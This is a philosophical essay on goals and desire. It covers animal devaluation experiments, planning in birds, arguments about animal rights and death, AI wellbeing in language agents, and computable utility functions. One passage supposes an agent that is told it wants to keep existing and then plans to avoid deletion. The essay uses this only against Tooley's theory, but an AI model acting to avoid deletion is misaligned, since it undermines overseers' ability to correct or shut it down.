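A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing because it wants the food, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever sets off the pressing. Someone who has moved house may likewise turn towards their old address at a familiar junction. A rat that presses because it wants food must somehow represent food, whereas one that presses out of habit need not represent any result of pressing. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of this research, makes much the same distinction between goal-directed actions, which animals perform with the goal in memory, and habits, which they perform without it.

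### Putting a rat off its food

Both kinds of rat press the lever in the same way, so watching them press doesn't distinguish them. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told them apart by a method now called *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food whether they pressed or not. They then put the rats off one of the foods by making them ill after they had eaten it. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food. When all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

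Nothing bad had happened to these rats while they were pressing, and no food came in the test, so they couldn't discover during it that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty. The control group's aversion was about as strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. If the food had merely strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the later illness would not have weakened that link.

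Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that behaviour which depends in this way on what an action brings about, and on how much the animal values that result, justifies attributing beliefs and desires to the animal. Some behaviour that looks just as purposeful fails this test. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a bowl of food that moved in the same direction as they did but twice as fast, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, so a chick that runs to its food may not be running *in order to* get it.

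The rats' success is good evidence that they meet the capacity version of the representation requirement, and something close to the explicit version, since a state that stands for one particular food affects whether they press. It doesn't show that the state is a symbol of the kind Fodor had in mind.

Long training changes the result. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams rewarded some rats for 100 presses and others for 500 before devaluing the food. Devaluation made the rats with 100 rewarded presses press less, but it did not change how much those with 500 pressed.

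The obvious conclusion is that the second group no longer had the food in mind. But Adams himself suggested, and Peter Holland later developed, the idea that these rats might still have represented what they were working for in less detail, as something good rather than something with a certain taste and smell. Becoming averse to that taste would then not affect their pressing. They would still have had a goal, though a vaguer one than before.

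Holland's version also explains why rats that learn two responses for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The difference between the foods still matters to them, so they still represent it. But in 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson gave two groups of rats similar amounts of two foods. The first group worked for both foods, and the second worked for one and got the other free. Only the first group stayed sensitive, so experience of two foods is not enough to keep rats sensitive to devaluation.

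Klossek and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 42 children aged three and four. Touching one butterfly on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching another played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the others saw one at a time. Children in both groups earned about ten clips of each cartoon. They then had to watch the same three clips of one cartoon five times. Afterward, the butterflies came back for a minute, but touching them no longer played clips. The children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly that had played the other cartoon, but those who had seen one butterfly at a time did not.

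Yet a child of that age can tell you which cartoon she would rather watch. Her failure on the test shows how she came to touch the butterfly, but it doesn't show what she can want. The same caution applies to infants who cannot yet talk. Kenward and colleagues (2009) found that two-year-olds took account of a change in a toy's value when deciding whether to press a button that would release it, but found no sign of this in younger infants. The younger infants may be unable to act for the sake of a result, or they may have been unable to do so only in that game.

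### Why people are harder to train

If long practice removes the goal from memory, it should do so in people too. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that only one published experiment had shown this. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then let them eat as much as they liked of one snack. Having had enough of that snack affected key pressing less in the three-day group.

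De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar result and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Thirty-six of them had 6 practice trials and thirty-eight had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it was safe. The students who had practiced longer were no more inclined to keep protecting that wrist.

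Two of the attempts copied the snack experiment closely. The table shows how much people's presses per second changed between the end of training and the test.

| | Average presses in training | Change for the snack they still wanted | Change for the snack they had eaten their fill of | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| First copy, 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
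| Second copy, 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Second copy, 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If the longer training had produced habits, the difference in the last column should have been smaller after three days. It was slightly larger in the first replication and almost the same in the second. In both, a Bayesian comparison favoured no effect of training length by a factor of nearly four. The three-day group in the second replication did report more than the one-day group that they had pressed without having to remember to. So pressing may have felt more like a habit to them, even though they stopped when they no longer wanted the snack.

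Later work has had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports success with a phone game, in which longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the keenest players, who had trained most, were more likely than others to remain sensitive. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the other standard test, in which a response that used to earn a reward starts to prevent it. This test didn't reveal any habits.

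The doubtful part of this research is therefore the claim that practice turns people's actions into habits. The finding that animals with moderate training work less for a food they no longer want has held up well, and it matters more for the representation requirement. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports the same result in mice that had just spent 45 minutes drinking the flavour they had been working for.

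### What hunger does to a rat's goals

In 1992 Bernard Balleine tested whether a change in hunger immediately changes how hard a rat works for food. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, he trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed one group until they were full and kept another hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats that are suddenly full do not immediately press less, and rats that learned to press when well fed do not immediately press more when hungry. In both cases they change only after they have eaten that food in their new state.

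The same is true of thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry pellets and the other for sugar water. When they became thirsty, they did more of the action that earned sugar water only if they had already drunk some while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine explain in *Motivational control of goal directed action* that an animal has to learn what a thing is worth to it in a given state by experiencing it in that state. They call this *incentive learning*.

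Incentive learning may also explain how illness puts a rat off its food. In their early experiments, Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once, after a single session of pressing for sugar water. The rats pressed less the next time only if they had tasted the sugar water again in between and now found it disgusting. Robert Rescorla then reported that rats did not need the second taste. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that whether rats needed it depended on how close an action was to the food. In the early experiments the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel, and they were always quick to stop pushing the panel.

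In one experiment, researchers trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They made half the rats ill straight after the session and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test the next day with no sugar water, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats made ill straight after the session performed the second action less. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after their illness also performed the first action less.

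When a rat has been ill but hasn't tasted the sugar water since, its first action suggests that it still wants the sugar water, but its second suggests that it doesn't. This is a problem for defining a desire as a disposition to do *whatever* the agent believes will bring something about, because the rat has learned that both actions are necessary. Balleine and colleagues think that signs of the food's arrival affect the rat directly when it is near the food, whereas further away it relies on what it remembers the food to be worth. If so, the goal of the rat's first action is based on an out-of-date opinion, like Homer's when he unwraps the chocolate bar he loved as a child.

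This remembered worth also bears on theories that identify wanting something with seeing it as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such theories as puzzling when applied to rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. A stored record of how good the sugar water was when the rat was thirsty is perhaps a crude way of representing something as good. The record is not a concept of goodness, but these theories might not require one.

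### Tomorrow's breakfast

If an animal can learn how much a food is worth to it when hungry only by eating that food while hungry, it seems unlikely to be able to plan ahead. Some psychologists have held that only humans can act to meet a need they do not yet feel. Western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later, are the best-known challenge to this claim.

Raby and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, shut each jay in one of two rooms on alternate mornings. The jay always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. On an evening after six such mornings, the researchers gave the jays whole pine nuts and let them hide the nuts in either room. The jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. They had never hidden food there before, so they could not have learned from experience that doing so would help. In a second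 experiment, one room served peanuts and the other dog kibble, and the jays tended to hide each food in the room that didn't serve it.

In the second experiment the jays had breakfast in both rooms, which counts against the idea that they stored food only because the first room reminded them of being hungry. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis explained both experiments by suggesting that jays may have an inborn tendency to spread their food around, and so hide a food wherever they have not been finding it. A jay could do this without representing tomorrow.

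Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tried to answer this kind of doubt in the same year. They let jays eat their fill of one food before hiding two foods, and their fill of the other before recovering what they had hidden. The jays came to hide more of the food they were tired of, which was the one they would want later. But they did this only after going through the procedure once, so they may simply have learned which food had been worth hiding.

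Ravens have done something similar with objects they do not naturally store. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a particular stone into it. They took the box away, let the ravens choose one item from a tray holding the stone and several useless objects, and brought the box back fifteen minutes later. The ravens took the stone and used it about four times in five. They did as well with a token they could exchange for food, and still succeeded when the delay was seventeen hours. They usually chose the stone over a small piece of food they could have eaten at once.

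Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the ravens had often used the stone to get food and had never got food from the other objects. Johan Lind made this objection precise by simulating a learner for which anything that regularly leads to food becomes rewarding in itself. The learner had no representation of the future, but it chose the tool about as often as the ravens did. On this account, ravens take the stone because they have come to like it.

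Outcome devaluation could help decide between these explanations. If experimenters made the food in the box unappealing to the ravens before offering them the tray, a raven that was planning to get that food should leave the stone, while one that merely liked the stone should still take it. For now, the evidence that rats have goals is much stronger than the evidence that any bird has goals for the next day. Even a jay that wants breakfast tomorrow need not have any thought of *being alive* tomorrow, which several moral arguments require.

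### No language, no desires

The most sweeping of these arguments would deny that even the rat wants anything. R. G. Frey gave it in *Interests and Rights* (1980). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a being with interests can have moral rights.
2. Having interests requires having desires, and needs are not enough. A tractor needs oil, but it has no interest in getting any.
3. To desire something, one must believe that one lacks it. A collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible believes that his collection doesn't include one.
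4. To believe something is to believe that a certain sentence is true.
5. A creature without language cannot believe that a sentence is true.
6. So a creature without language has no beliefs, no desires, no interests and no rights.

This argument uses the representation requirement with an unusually demanding account of representation, and it excludes infants as well as animals. The fourth step is the weakest. If believing that the window is shut means believing that the sentence "The window is shut" is true, then Ann must have a second belief, about that sentence. By the same rule, having that belief means having a third, about a longer sentence, and so on forever. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), pointed out that children could never learn to talk on Frey's account, because a child learning the word "ball" must already believe there is something there for people to be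 talking about.

Donald Davidson had given better reasons for connecting belief with language in *Thought and Talk* (1975), and later in *Rational Animals*. In an example he borrowed from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, though the cat has gone up the maple next to it. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. That oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat went up last time. Davidson thought there was no way to tell whether a creature that cannot talk thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He argued that to have a belief about a tree, one must have many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and it is hard to see what in the dog's behaviour could show that it has them.

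Davidson's second argument begins with surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that what I believed was false. Davidson held that a creature can have beliefs only if it can be surprised in this way. He thought such surprise requires the concept of a belief, which a creature can acquire only by using language with others.

David DeGrazia rejects both arguments in *Taking Animals Seriously* (1996). A creature can be surprised without thinking about its own beliefs, because surprise only requires expecting one thing and encountering another. Baillargeon's infants presumably expected a solid object to stop the screen, but had no concept of an expectation.

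The dog can have a belief about the tree even if no human sentence fits that belief exactly, just as a frog can have a goal that is vague. The devaluation experiments also show that what an animal represents can be fairly definite. Rats that have gone off one food stop working for it but keep working for another, so whatever guides them distinguishes the two. Davidson could reply that this is still not a belief, because the rat has no idea that it might be mistaken. But a creature does not need a belief in that sense to pursue a goal, so Frey's third step is no longer plausible if "belief" is used that way.

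Regan and DeGrazia dispute what Frey assumes about representation. They can do so without denying that interests depend on desires, although neither thinks a being's interests are limited to what it desires. Their disagreement with Frey on that last point matters more when the harm is death.

### Wanting to go on living

Tooley accepts that a kitten has desires, including the desire to be free of pain, and that torturing it is therefore wrong. His argument concerns only the right to life. On his account, someone has a right to a thing if, roughly, others ought not to deprive her of it *if* she wants it, and a right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences. Nobody can want that without having a concept of such a continuing subject and believing that she is one. He concludes that only beings with this concept have a right to life, which excludes newborn babies.

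Sleeping people do not seem to want anything, and a slave may have been brought up not to want his freedom. Tooley therefore allowed that someone can keep a right without the desire, if the desire is missing because of unconsciousness, emotional disturbance or indoctrination. He did not extend this exception to babies, even though they will want to go on living in a few years' time, because he argued that being on the way to having a desire does not give a being the right. He imagined a chemical that, once injected, would slowly give a kitten a mind like ours. It would not be wrong to leave kittens uninjected. Nor, he thought, would it be seriously wrong to stop the process in an injected kitten before its mind had changed, even by killing it.

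Tooley is probably right that a baby cannot want to go on existing as a subject of experiences. Nothing in the experiments on infants, rats or jays suggests that any of them can. But his account of rights has an awkward consequence for animals that plan. Suppose a raven really takes a stone at night because it wants to get the food out of the box tomorrow. Someone who kills it that night deprives it of something it wants, and we can say what it wants without assuming that it has a concept of a continuing self. On Tooley's own principle, this seems a reason not to kill the raven, even if it has no right to life as such.

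Regan rejects the principle. He bases rights on being a "subject of a life", which involves having perceptions, memories, desires, feelings and some sense of the future, and having a life that can go better or worse for the one living it. He thinks that normal mammals over a year old clearly meet this condition, and that they don't also have to *want* to remain subjects of a life to have rights. Regan thus disputes Tooley's step from desire to rights without disputing his claim about concepts.

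In *Death, Misfortune and Species Inequality* (1981), Ruth Cigman asks, without relying on a theory of rights, when death is a misfortune for the one who dies. She answers with an idea from Bernard Williams. Many desires are conditional on being alive. A man who wants his toothache treated does not want to stay alive just to have it treated. A *categorical* desire, such as the desire to finish a novel or bring up a child, gives a person a reason to stay alive. Cigman holds that death is a misfortune only for a being capable of categorical desires. She thinks that animals are not capable of them, because such desires require an understanding of life as something valuable that one can lose.

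It isn't clear that categorical desires require a concept of life. Wanting to live for its own sake certainly does. But a bird may simply want its chicks to be fed, not want them to be fed *provided that it is alive*. If the condition has to be part of the desire's content, the conditional desire requires the concept of being alive, and the bird's simpler, categorical desire does not. Cigman could reply that a desire is categorical if it would give the creature a reason to live, whatever the desire's content, and that an animal cannot have such a reason without understanding what it would lose by dying.

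Most of her critics have objected to a different step. Regan says that death harms an animal by depriving it of the satisfactions it would have had, whether or not it ever thought about them. DeGrazia similarly holds that death takes away valuable opportunities. On this view, death can be bad for a dog that has no desire to live, just as scurvy is bad for a sailor who has no desire for vitamin C.

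This reply has a cost, since a newborn baby usually has more life to lose than a woman of thirty, and few people think that its death is the greater misfortune. Jeff McMahan tries to avoid this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) by taking account of how closely a being is connected to its own future through memories, intentions and the like. In a simplified form,

strength of interest in going on living = value of the future lost × strength of psychological connection to it.

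Suppose that a woman's future would be worth 100 and her connection to it is 0.9, that a newborn's future would be worth 150 and its connection is 0.1, and that a dog's future would be worth 20 and its connection is 0.3. Multiplying these invented numbers gives an interest in living of 90 for the woman, 15 for the newborn and 6 for the dog. On this theory, the newborn and the dog both lose something by dying, even though neither can want to live, and the woman loses most. If jays or ravens plan for tomorrow, this would strengthen their connection to the future and make their deaths somewhat worse.

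So McMahan, like Regan and DeGrazia, can accept everything Tooley and Cigman say about what animals can want. What a being can represent affects how bad its death is, but not whether its death is bad for it at all. This seems the right place to attack Tooley's and Cigman's arguments, because we already accept that things can be good for people who have never thought of them, and it would be strange if continued life were the one exception.

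### The party in Smallville

The same premises can also support the conclusion that a being *does* have moral claims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems have desires and therefore, quite possibly, lives that can go well or badly. Their examples are *language agents*, programs that combine a large language model with files in which the program records in English what it has observed, what it plans to do and what it wants.

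They focus on the characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Its program passed this goal to the language model with a summary of recent events, and the model produced plans. The character visited every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and changed its plans to suit them.

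Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini work through the main theories of desire, and most of them imply that the character wants to hold a party. It is disposed to act in ways that would bring about the party if its records were true. An observer can best explain its many conversations by supposing that it wants a party. It also meets Fodor's requirement for inner sentences, since a sentence about the party is stored in its memory and affects what it does. They conclude that its language of thought is English. Some theories may give a different answer, including those that require a capacity for conscious pleasure and those that define desire by the way human brains work. Nothing in Smallville trains the underlying model with rewards, so Schroeder's theory probably gives a different answer too, although they don't apply it to this case.

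Müller's argument that a program would run just as well with different labels doesn't apply to the claim about inner sentences, because the words in the character's file affect what the system does. If someone changed "party" to "funeral" in that file, the language model would produce different plans, and the character would presumably behave differently. A critic can still say that "party" means something only to the people from whose writing the model learned it.

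On a popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that the one who lives it gets what it wants. If the character wants to hold a party and holds one, its life has gone a little better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that other theories count knowledge and achievement as good in themselves, and that language agents could have some of those goods too. They think the matter is uncertain and may always be, and that it would be wrong to reduce an AI's wellbeing without some benefit to outweigh it.

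Some philosophers who accept the popular theory would reject this use of it. Chris Heathwood holds that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is *genuinely attracted* to the thing, and not just disposed to pursue it, so Quinn's man gains nothing when he turns on another radio. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a disposition might count as genuine attraction just because it arises in the normal way, by reasoning from one's basic goals, as with the party invitations. This makes it rather easy to be attracted to things. The trouble with the radio case seems to be that the man sees nothing appealing in having radios on, and that might still be true if he had reasoned from that goal to a plan for finding more of them. James Fanciullo, in *Are Current AI Systems Capable of Well-Being?* (2025), argues more generally that the leading versions of all the main theories of wellbeing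 do not have the consequences that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw from them.

Another objection is that the argument would imply that characters in novels have wellbeing. A novelist might invent people with definite beliefs and desires and then work out what each of them would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to exclude such cases by comparing them to a marionette. The puppeteer's thoughts about each of the marionette's movements explain that movement, and anything whose behavior is explained this way has no mind of its own. They think the same test excludes companies, because when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer has to file the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

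It is less clear that language agents pass the test. The language model is given a description of a character and produces what that character would do next, which sounds much like the novelist's job. If the model has thoughts about the character, then the character is a marionette. They could reply that the model has no such thoughts, or that it is part of the agent rather than its puppeteer, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. Which reply is right depends on what happens inside language models.

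Many people will object that nothing can go well or badly for a thing that isn't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents might be conscious according to some scientific theories, and that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness anyway. They argue that a sleeper's life can improve if something she wants happens during the night. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. If it then gained a single unchanging experience of a white field, it would be hard to believe that its successes had only then begun to benefit it. They conclude that if those successes benefit it afterwards, they must have benefited it before.

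The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the being's successes don't benefit it either before or after, because the white field has nothing to do with anything it wants. For a desire to matter to wellbeing, a being might need to be able to feel something about what it wants. The sleeper meets this condition, since she will be pleased when she wakes up. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call it ad hoc to invent a special class of desires that matter to wellbeing, but Heathwood had a reason for distinguishing such a class that was unrelated to machines.

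Language agents also pose a problem for Tooley. A programmer could add the sentence "You want to go on existing as a subject of experiences" to a character's file, and the character would then make plans to avoid deletion. Theories that imply the character can want a party also imply that it now wants to go on existing, which no newborn baby does. If that desire were enough for a right to life, the character would have the right and the baby would not. Tooley can reply that the character has no experiences to continue. But then a capacity for experience matters at least as much as the concept of a continuing self, and the baby already has that capacity.

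## Utility and reward functions that a finite agent can use

The party planner in Smallville has its goal written in English in a file. Decision theorists and designers of AI systems more often describe a goal as a mathematical function, such as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. Such a function may be only an observer's summary of the agent's choices, but if the agent itself uses the function, it must be able to work out at least some of the numbers. The requirement that an agent represent its goal then becomes a requirement about how many of the numbers it can work out, and from what information.

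### A number for every possible world

On the strictest view, an agent must be able to calculate the utility of any complete world it is given. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, calls this view "reductive utility" and rejects it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). As he describes it, the view combines three claims: the agent's beliefs are about complete ways the physical world could be, down to the last particle; its utility function gives each of these worlds a number that the physical facts fully determine; and a computer program could calculate that number from those facts.

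Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he has met the whole view only in conversation. But the last claim is appealing because an agent has to use its utility function to make choices, and it is hard to see how it could use one it cannot calculate.

Suppose, though, that an agent wants there to be beauty in the world. On this view a world is a list of facts about particles, and beauty isn't on the list. As Demski points out, the utility function must therefore contain a beauty detector that works on particles. Even the adequacy version of the representation requirement is far weaker than this, since it only requires that the agent can tell fulfilment from failure. An owl that wants to eat a vole would have to be able to find the eaten vole in a description of every particle in the universe, and a person who wants a pension would have to be able to do the same for the pension.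 Neither could do this, so if having a goal required it, there would be hardly any goals.

A defender could reply that the complete function is an idealisation that no real agent contains. But then the argument that the function must be computable fails, because it assumes that the agent has to calculate with it.

### The button

Computability also rules out some goals for agents that know all of physics. We can represent a world as an endless string of 0s and 1s, each digit answering one yes-or-no question about it. A program computes the utility function U if, given any world and any margin of error ε, it eventually stops and prints a number within ε of that world's utility. The program can look up any digit, but because it stops, it looks up only finitely many. If it looks up nothing beyond the Nth digit, it will go through the same steps and print the same number for any other world with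 the same first N digits. That number is within ε of both worlds' utilities, so the two utilities differ by at most 2ε.

If a utility function is computable, then for any world and any desired accuracy, some finite list of facts about the world is enough to determine its utility to that accuracy, whatever else is true of the world. Mathematicians call this property *continuity*.

In Demski's example of a goal without this property, an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. It can put off pressing the button for a day without losing anything, but if it puts it off every day, it gets −10. One can write each world as a string such as 0001000…, with a 1 on the day of the press. A program that searches for the 1 and then prints 10 works on every string except the one with no 1, on which it searches forever.

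No program can compute this utility to within 1 for every world. Suppose one could. Given the never-pressed world, it would have to stop and print a number between −11 and −9 after reading only finitely many days, say the first 1,000. Given a world in which the agent first presses on day 1,001, it would read the same thousand zeros and print the same number, but the right answer is 10. A program that always prints −10 is right about the never-pressed world but wrong about every other.

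Making later presses worth less makes the goal computable. If a press on day n is worth 10/2ⁿ and never pressing is worth 0, then after ten days without a press the agent can get at most 10/2¹¹, or about 0.005. A program that needs to be accurate only to 0.01 can stop there and print 0.

People seem to have goals that reductive utility excludes. A woman may want her family's language never to die out. However many centuries it survives, it could still die out in the next one, so no finite list of facts guarantees that she gets what she wants. She might care less about distant centuries, but if she doesn't, it would be strange to tell her that she has no such goal. Someone who believes in reductive utility may still say that all sensible goals fit it, and that excluding the original goal is just as well, since an agent with that goal always seems to have a reason to put it off.

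### Keeping a running estimate

Neither she nor the agent with the button is ever handed a complete world to evaluate. What the agent needs each morning is an estimate of how things will turn out, which it can revise as the days go by. Suppose that it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and in general 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ on day n. After n idle days, the probabilities of the remaining days add up to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while never pressing still has its original 1/2. So

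P(it ever presses, given n idle days) = (1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

If this probability is p, the expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

| Idle days so far | Probability that it ever presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The arithmetic is easy, even though no program can compute the utility function whose expected value is in the last column. On the first morning, pressing the button is worth 10 and leaving it alone that day is worth −3.3, so the agent presses it. Demski uses such an agent to show that an agent can update its expectations consistently when its goal is not continuous. He doesn't offer it as a solution to the puzzle about putting things off.

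Isaac Levi objected that it makes no sense for an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz think such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Levi's objection matters little here, because an agent deciding whether to press today needs a probability only for pressing on later days, and it is not yet making those choices.

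The agent has to represent never pressing the button, but a short sentence is enough for that. It doesn't have to inspect infinitely many days, just as the widower who wants whatever garden his wife would have wanted doesn't have to picture it. The agent therefore meets the capacity version of the requirement and, if the sentence guides what it does, the explicit version too. It does not meet the adequacy version because, although it would know if it had succeeded, it could not observe on any day that it had failed. The woman is in the opposite position, since she could learn that the language had died out but never that it was safe for good. A patient who can't recognise arthritis can ask a doctor. The agent and the woman have nobody to ask, but their goals are still definite.

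### Desirability without complete worlds

The running estimate attaches numbers to propositions, such as "I leave the button alone today", instead of to worlds. Richard Jeffrey built a theory of rational preference this way, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces the theory with Leonard Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. Savage counted the swim as an outcome, with a value in its own right. But a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how good a prospect the swim is depends on how likely cramp and drowning are. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, "I swim", "I swim and get cramp" and "I swim, get cramp and drown" are all propositions, and each has a probability and a desirability.

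One rule connects them. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In words, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Tess thinks there is a 0.45 chance that she will swim without getting cramp, which she values at 20, a 0.049 chance that she will swim, get cramp and survive, which she values at 0, and a 0.001 chance that she will swim, get cramp and drown, which she values at −1,000. Then

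U(swim with cramp) = (0.049 × 0 + 0.001 × −1,000) / 0.05 = −20,

U(swim) = (0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × −20) / 0.5 = 16.

If staying on the beach is worth 10 to her, she prefers to swim.

She could divide drowning further. It is worse if it happens in front of her children, so −1,000 must itself be an average. In Bolker's version every proposition divides further in this way, so there is no lowest level. Broome still thinks of propositions as sets of possible worlds, but he points out that none of them contains just one world. Demski says that we need not assume there are worlds at all.

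Tess can value a general proposition without first valuing the most detailed ones. She might have given swimming a value of 16 based on past swims, without considering cramp. When she does think of it, the rule requires only that her numbers be consistent with each other, and she can revise whichever she trusts least. Balleine's rats seem to do something similar in learning how much sugar water is worth to them when they are thirsty. They attach a value to a kind of event without working out what the rest of the world would be like.

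Savage's own theory requires much more of an agent. If lemonade is better on hot days, the theory's outcomes must specify the weather, as Carla's takings had to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the agent must also have preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including the one that assigns lemonade in hot weather to a cold day. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent must rank this act even if she thinks no act could have those effects. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, she needs preferences only about propositions that she can entertain and thinks possible. A proposition that she cannot entertain has no desirability for her, so the theory comes close to building the capacity version into its mathematics.

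I think it is nearly right that a finite agent need represent only the events it compares, but Bolker's theorem doesn't show this. The theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided further, so there are infinitely many, and no finite agent has preferences about them all. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggests adopting the averaging rule as an axiom, alongside the ordinary rules of probability, instead of deriving it from preferences. The rule makes sense for Tess's handful of propositions as well as for infinitely many. This approach gives up the proof that anyone with sensible preferences must have numbers like hers, but that proof was about how preferences can be described, not about what goes on in a mind.

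The agent also has to know what its acts would cause. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin must each choose to be nice or nasty. You get 5 each if you are both nice and 1 each if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that your twin, who thinks as you do, will choose what you choose. Then the desirability of being nice is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty, so most people who care only about their own winnings would conclude that they should be nasty. Broome accepts that the theory goes wrong here as an account of what to *do*, but defends it as an account of how good things are, since you would be glad to learn that you were going to be nice. So Tess's numbers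 may be enough for her to want to swim, but an agent can't always choose well using only numbers like these.

### Language, updating and a random program

A critical review published with Demski's post argues that he has replaced a worked-out theory with a sketch. The reviewer agrees that it is more natural for an agent to value welfare or paperclips than arrangements of quantum fields, but thinks a full account would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities should change when the agent observes something. It would also have to include a proof that such agents behave sensibly. The reviewer also thinks an agent can keep a utility function and still cope when its picture of the world changes, and doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions for anything.

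The review's best argument is a variation on the button example. Suppose someone writes a computer program at random, tossing a coin for each digit, and runs it. The agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps, and never presses it if the program never stops. Anyone can calculate the probability of any particular record of the first hundred days, because a program can read only a limited number of its own digits in a hundred steps. But the probability that the agent *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, which is called Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy.

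If we call this number Ω, the expected utility of the arrangement is 20Ω − 10. If the agent is offered a certain utility of 3 instead, it should keep the arrangement only if Ω is more than 0.65. It can run more programs for longer and count those that have stopped, which gives it rising lower bounds on Ω. If Ω is more than 0.65, the agent will eventually find this out, but if Ω is less, it could go on counting forever without learning that it should have taken the 3.

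Valuing propositions instead of worlds doesn't make every goal manageable. In the original example, the agent could compute its estimates because its probabilities were simple. Demski hopes to handle harder cases with *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Its main condition is that nobody should be able to make unlimited money too easily by betting against those probabilities. He admits that it doesn't guarantee true beliefs about matters like whether a program ever stops. If waiting has some benefit, an agent that reasons this way could put off pressing the button forever while always coherently believing that it would eventually press it. Demski grants that we might well object to this if we had built the agent.

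The reviewer is right about all this, but the example shows only that the agent has trouble choosing. It still knows exactly what it wants, and would recognise a press if it saw one. It lacks a reliable way to rank the arrangement against a sure 3, much as Hana could recognise a fair division without knowing which unfair one was best.

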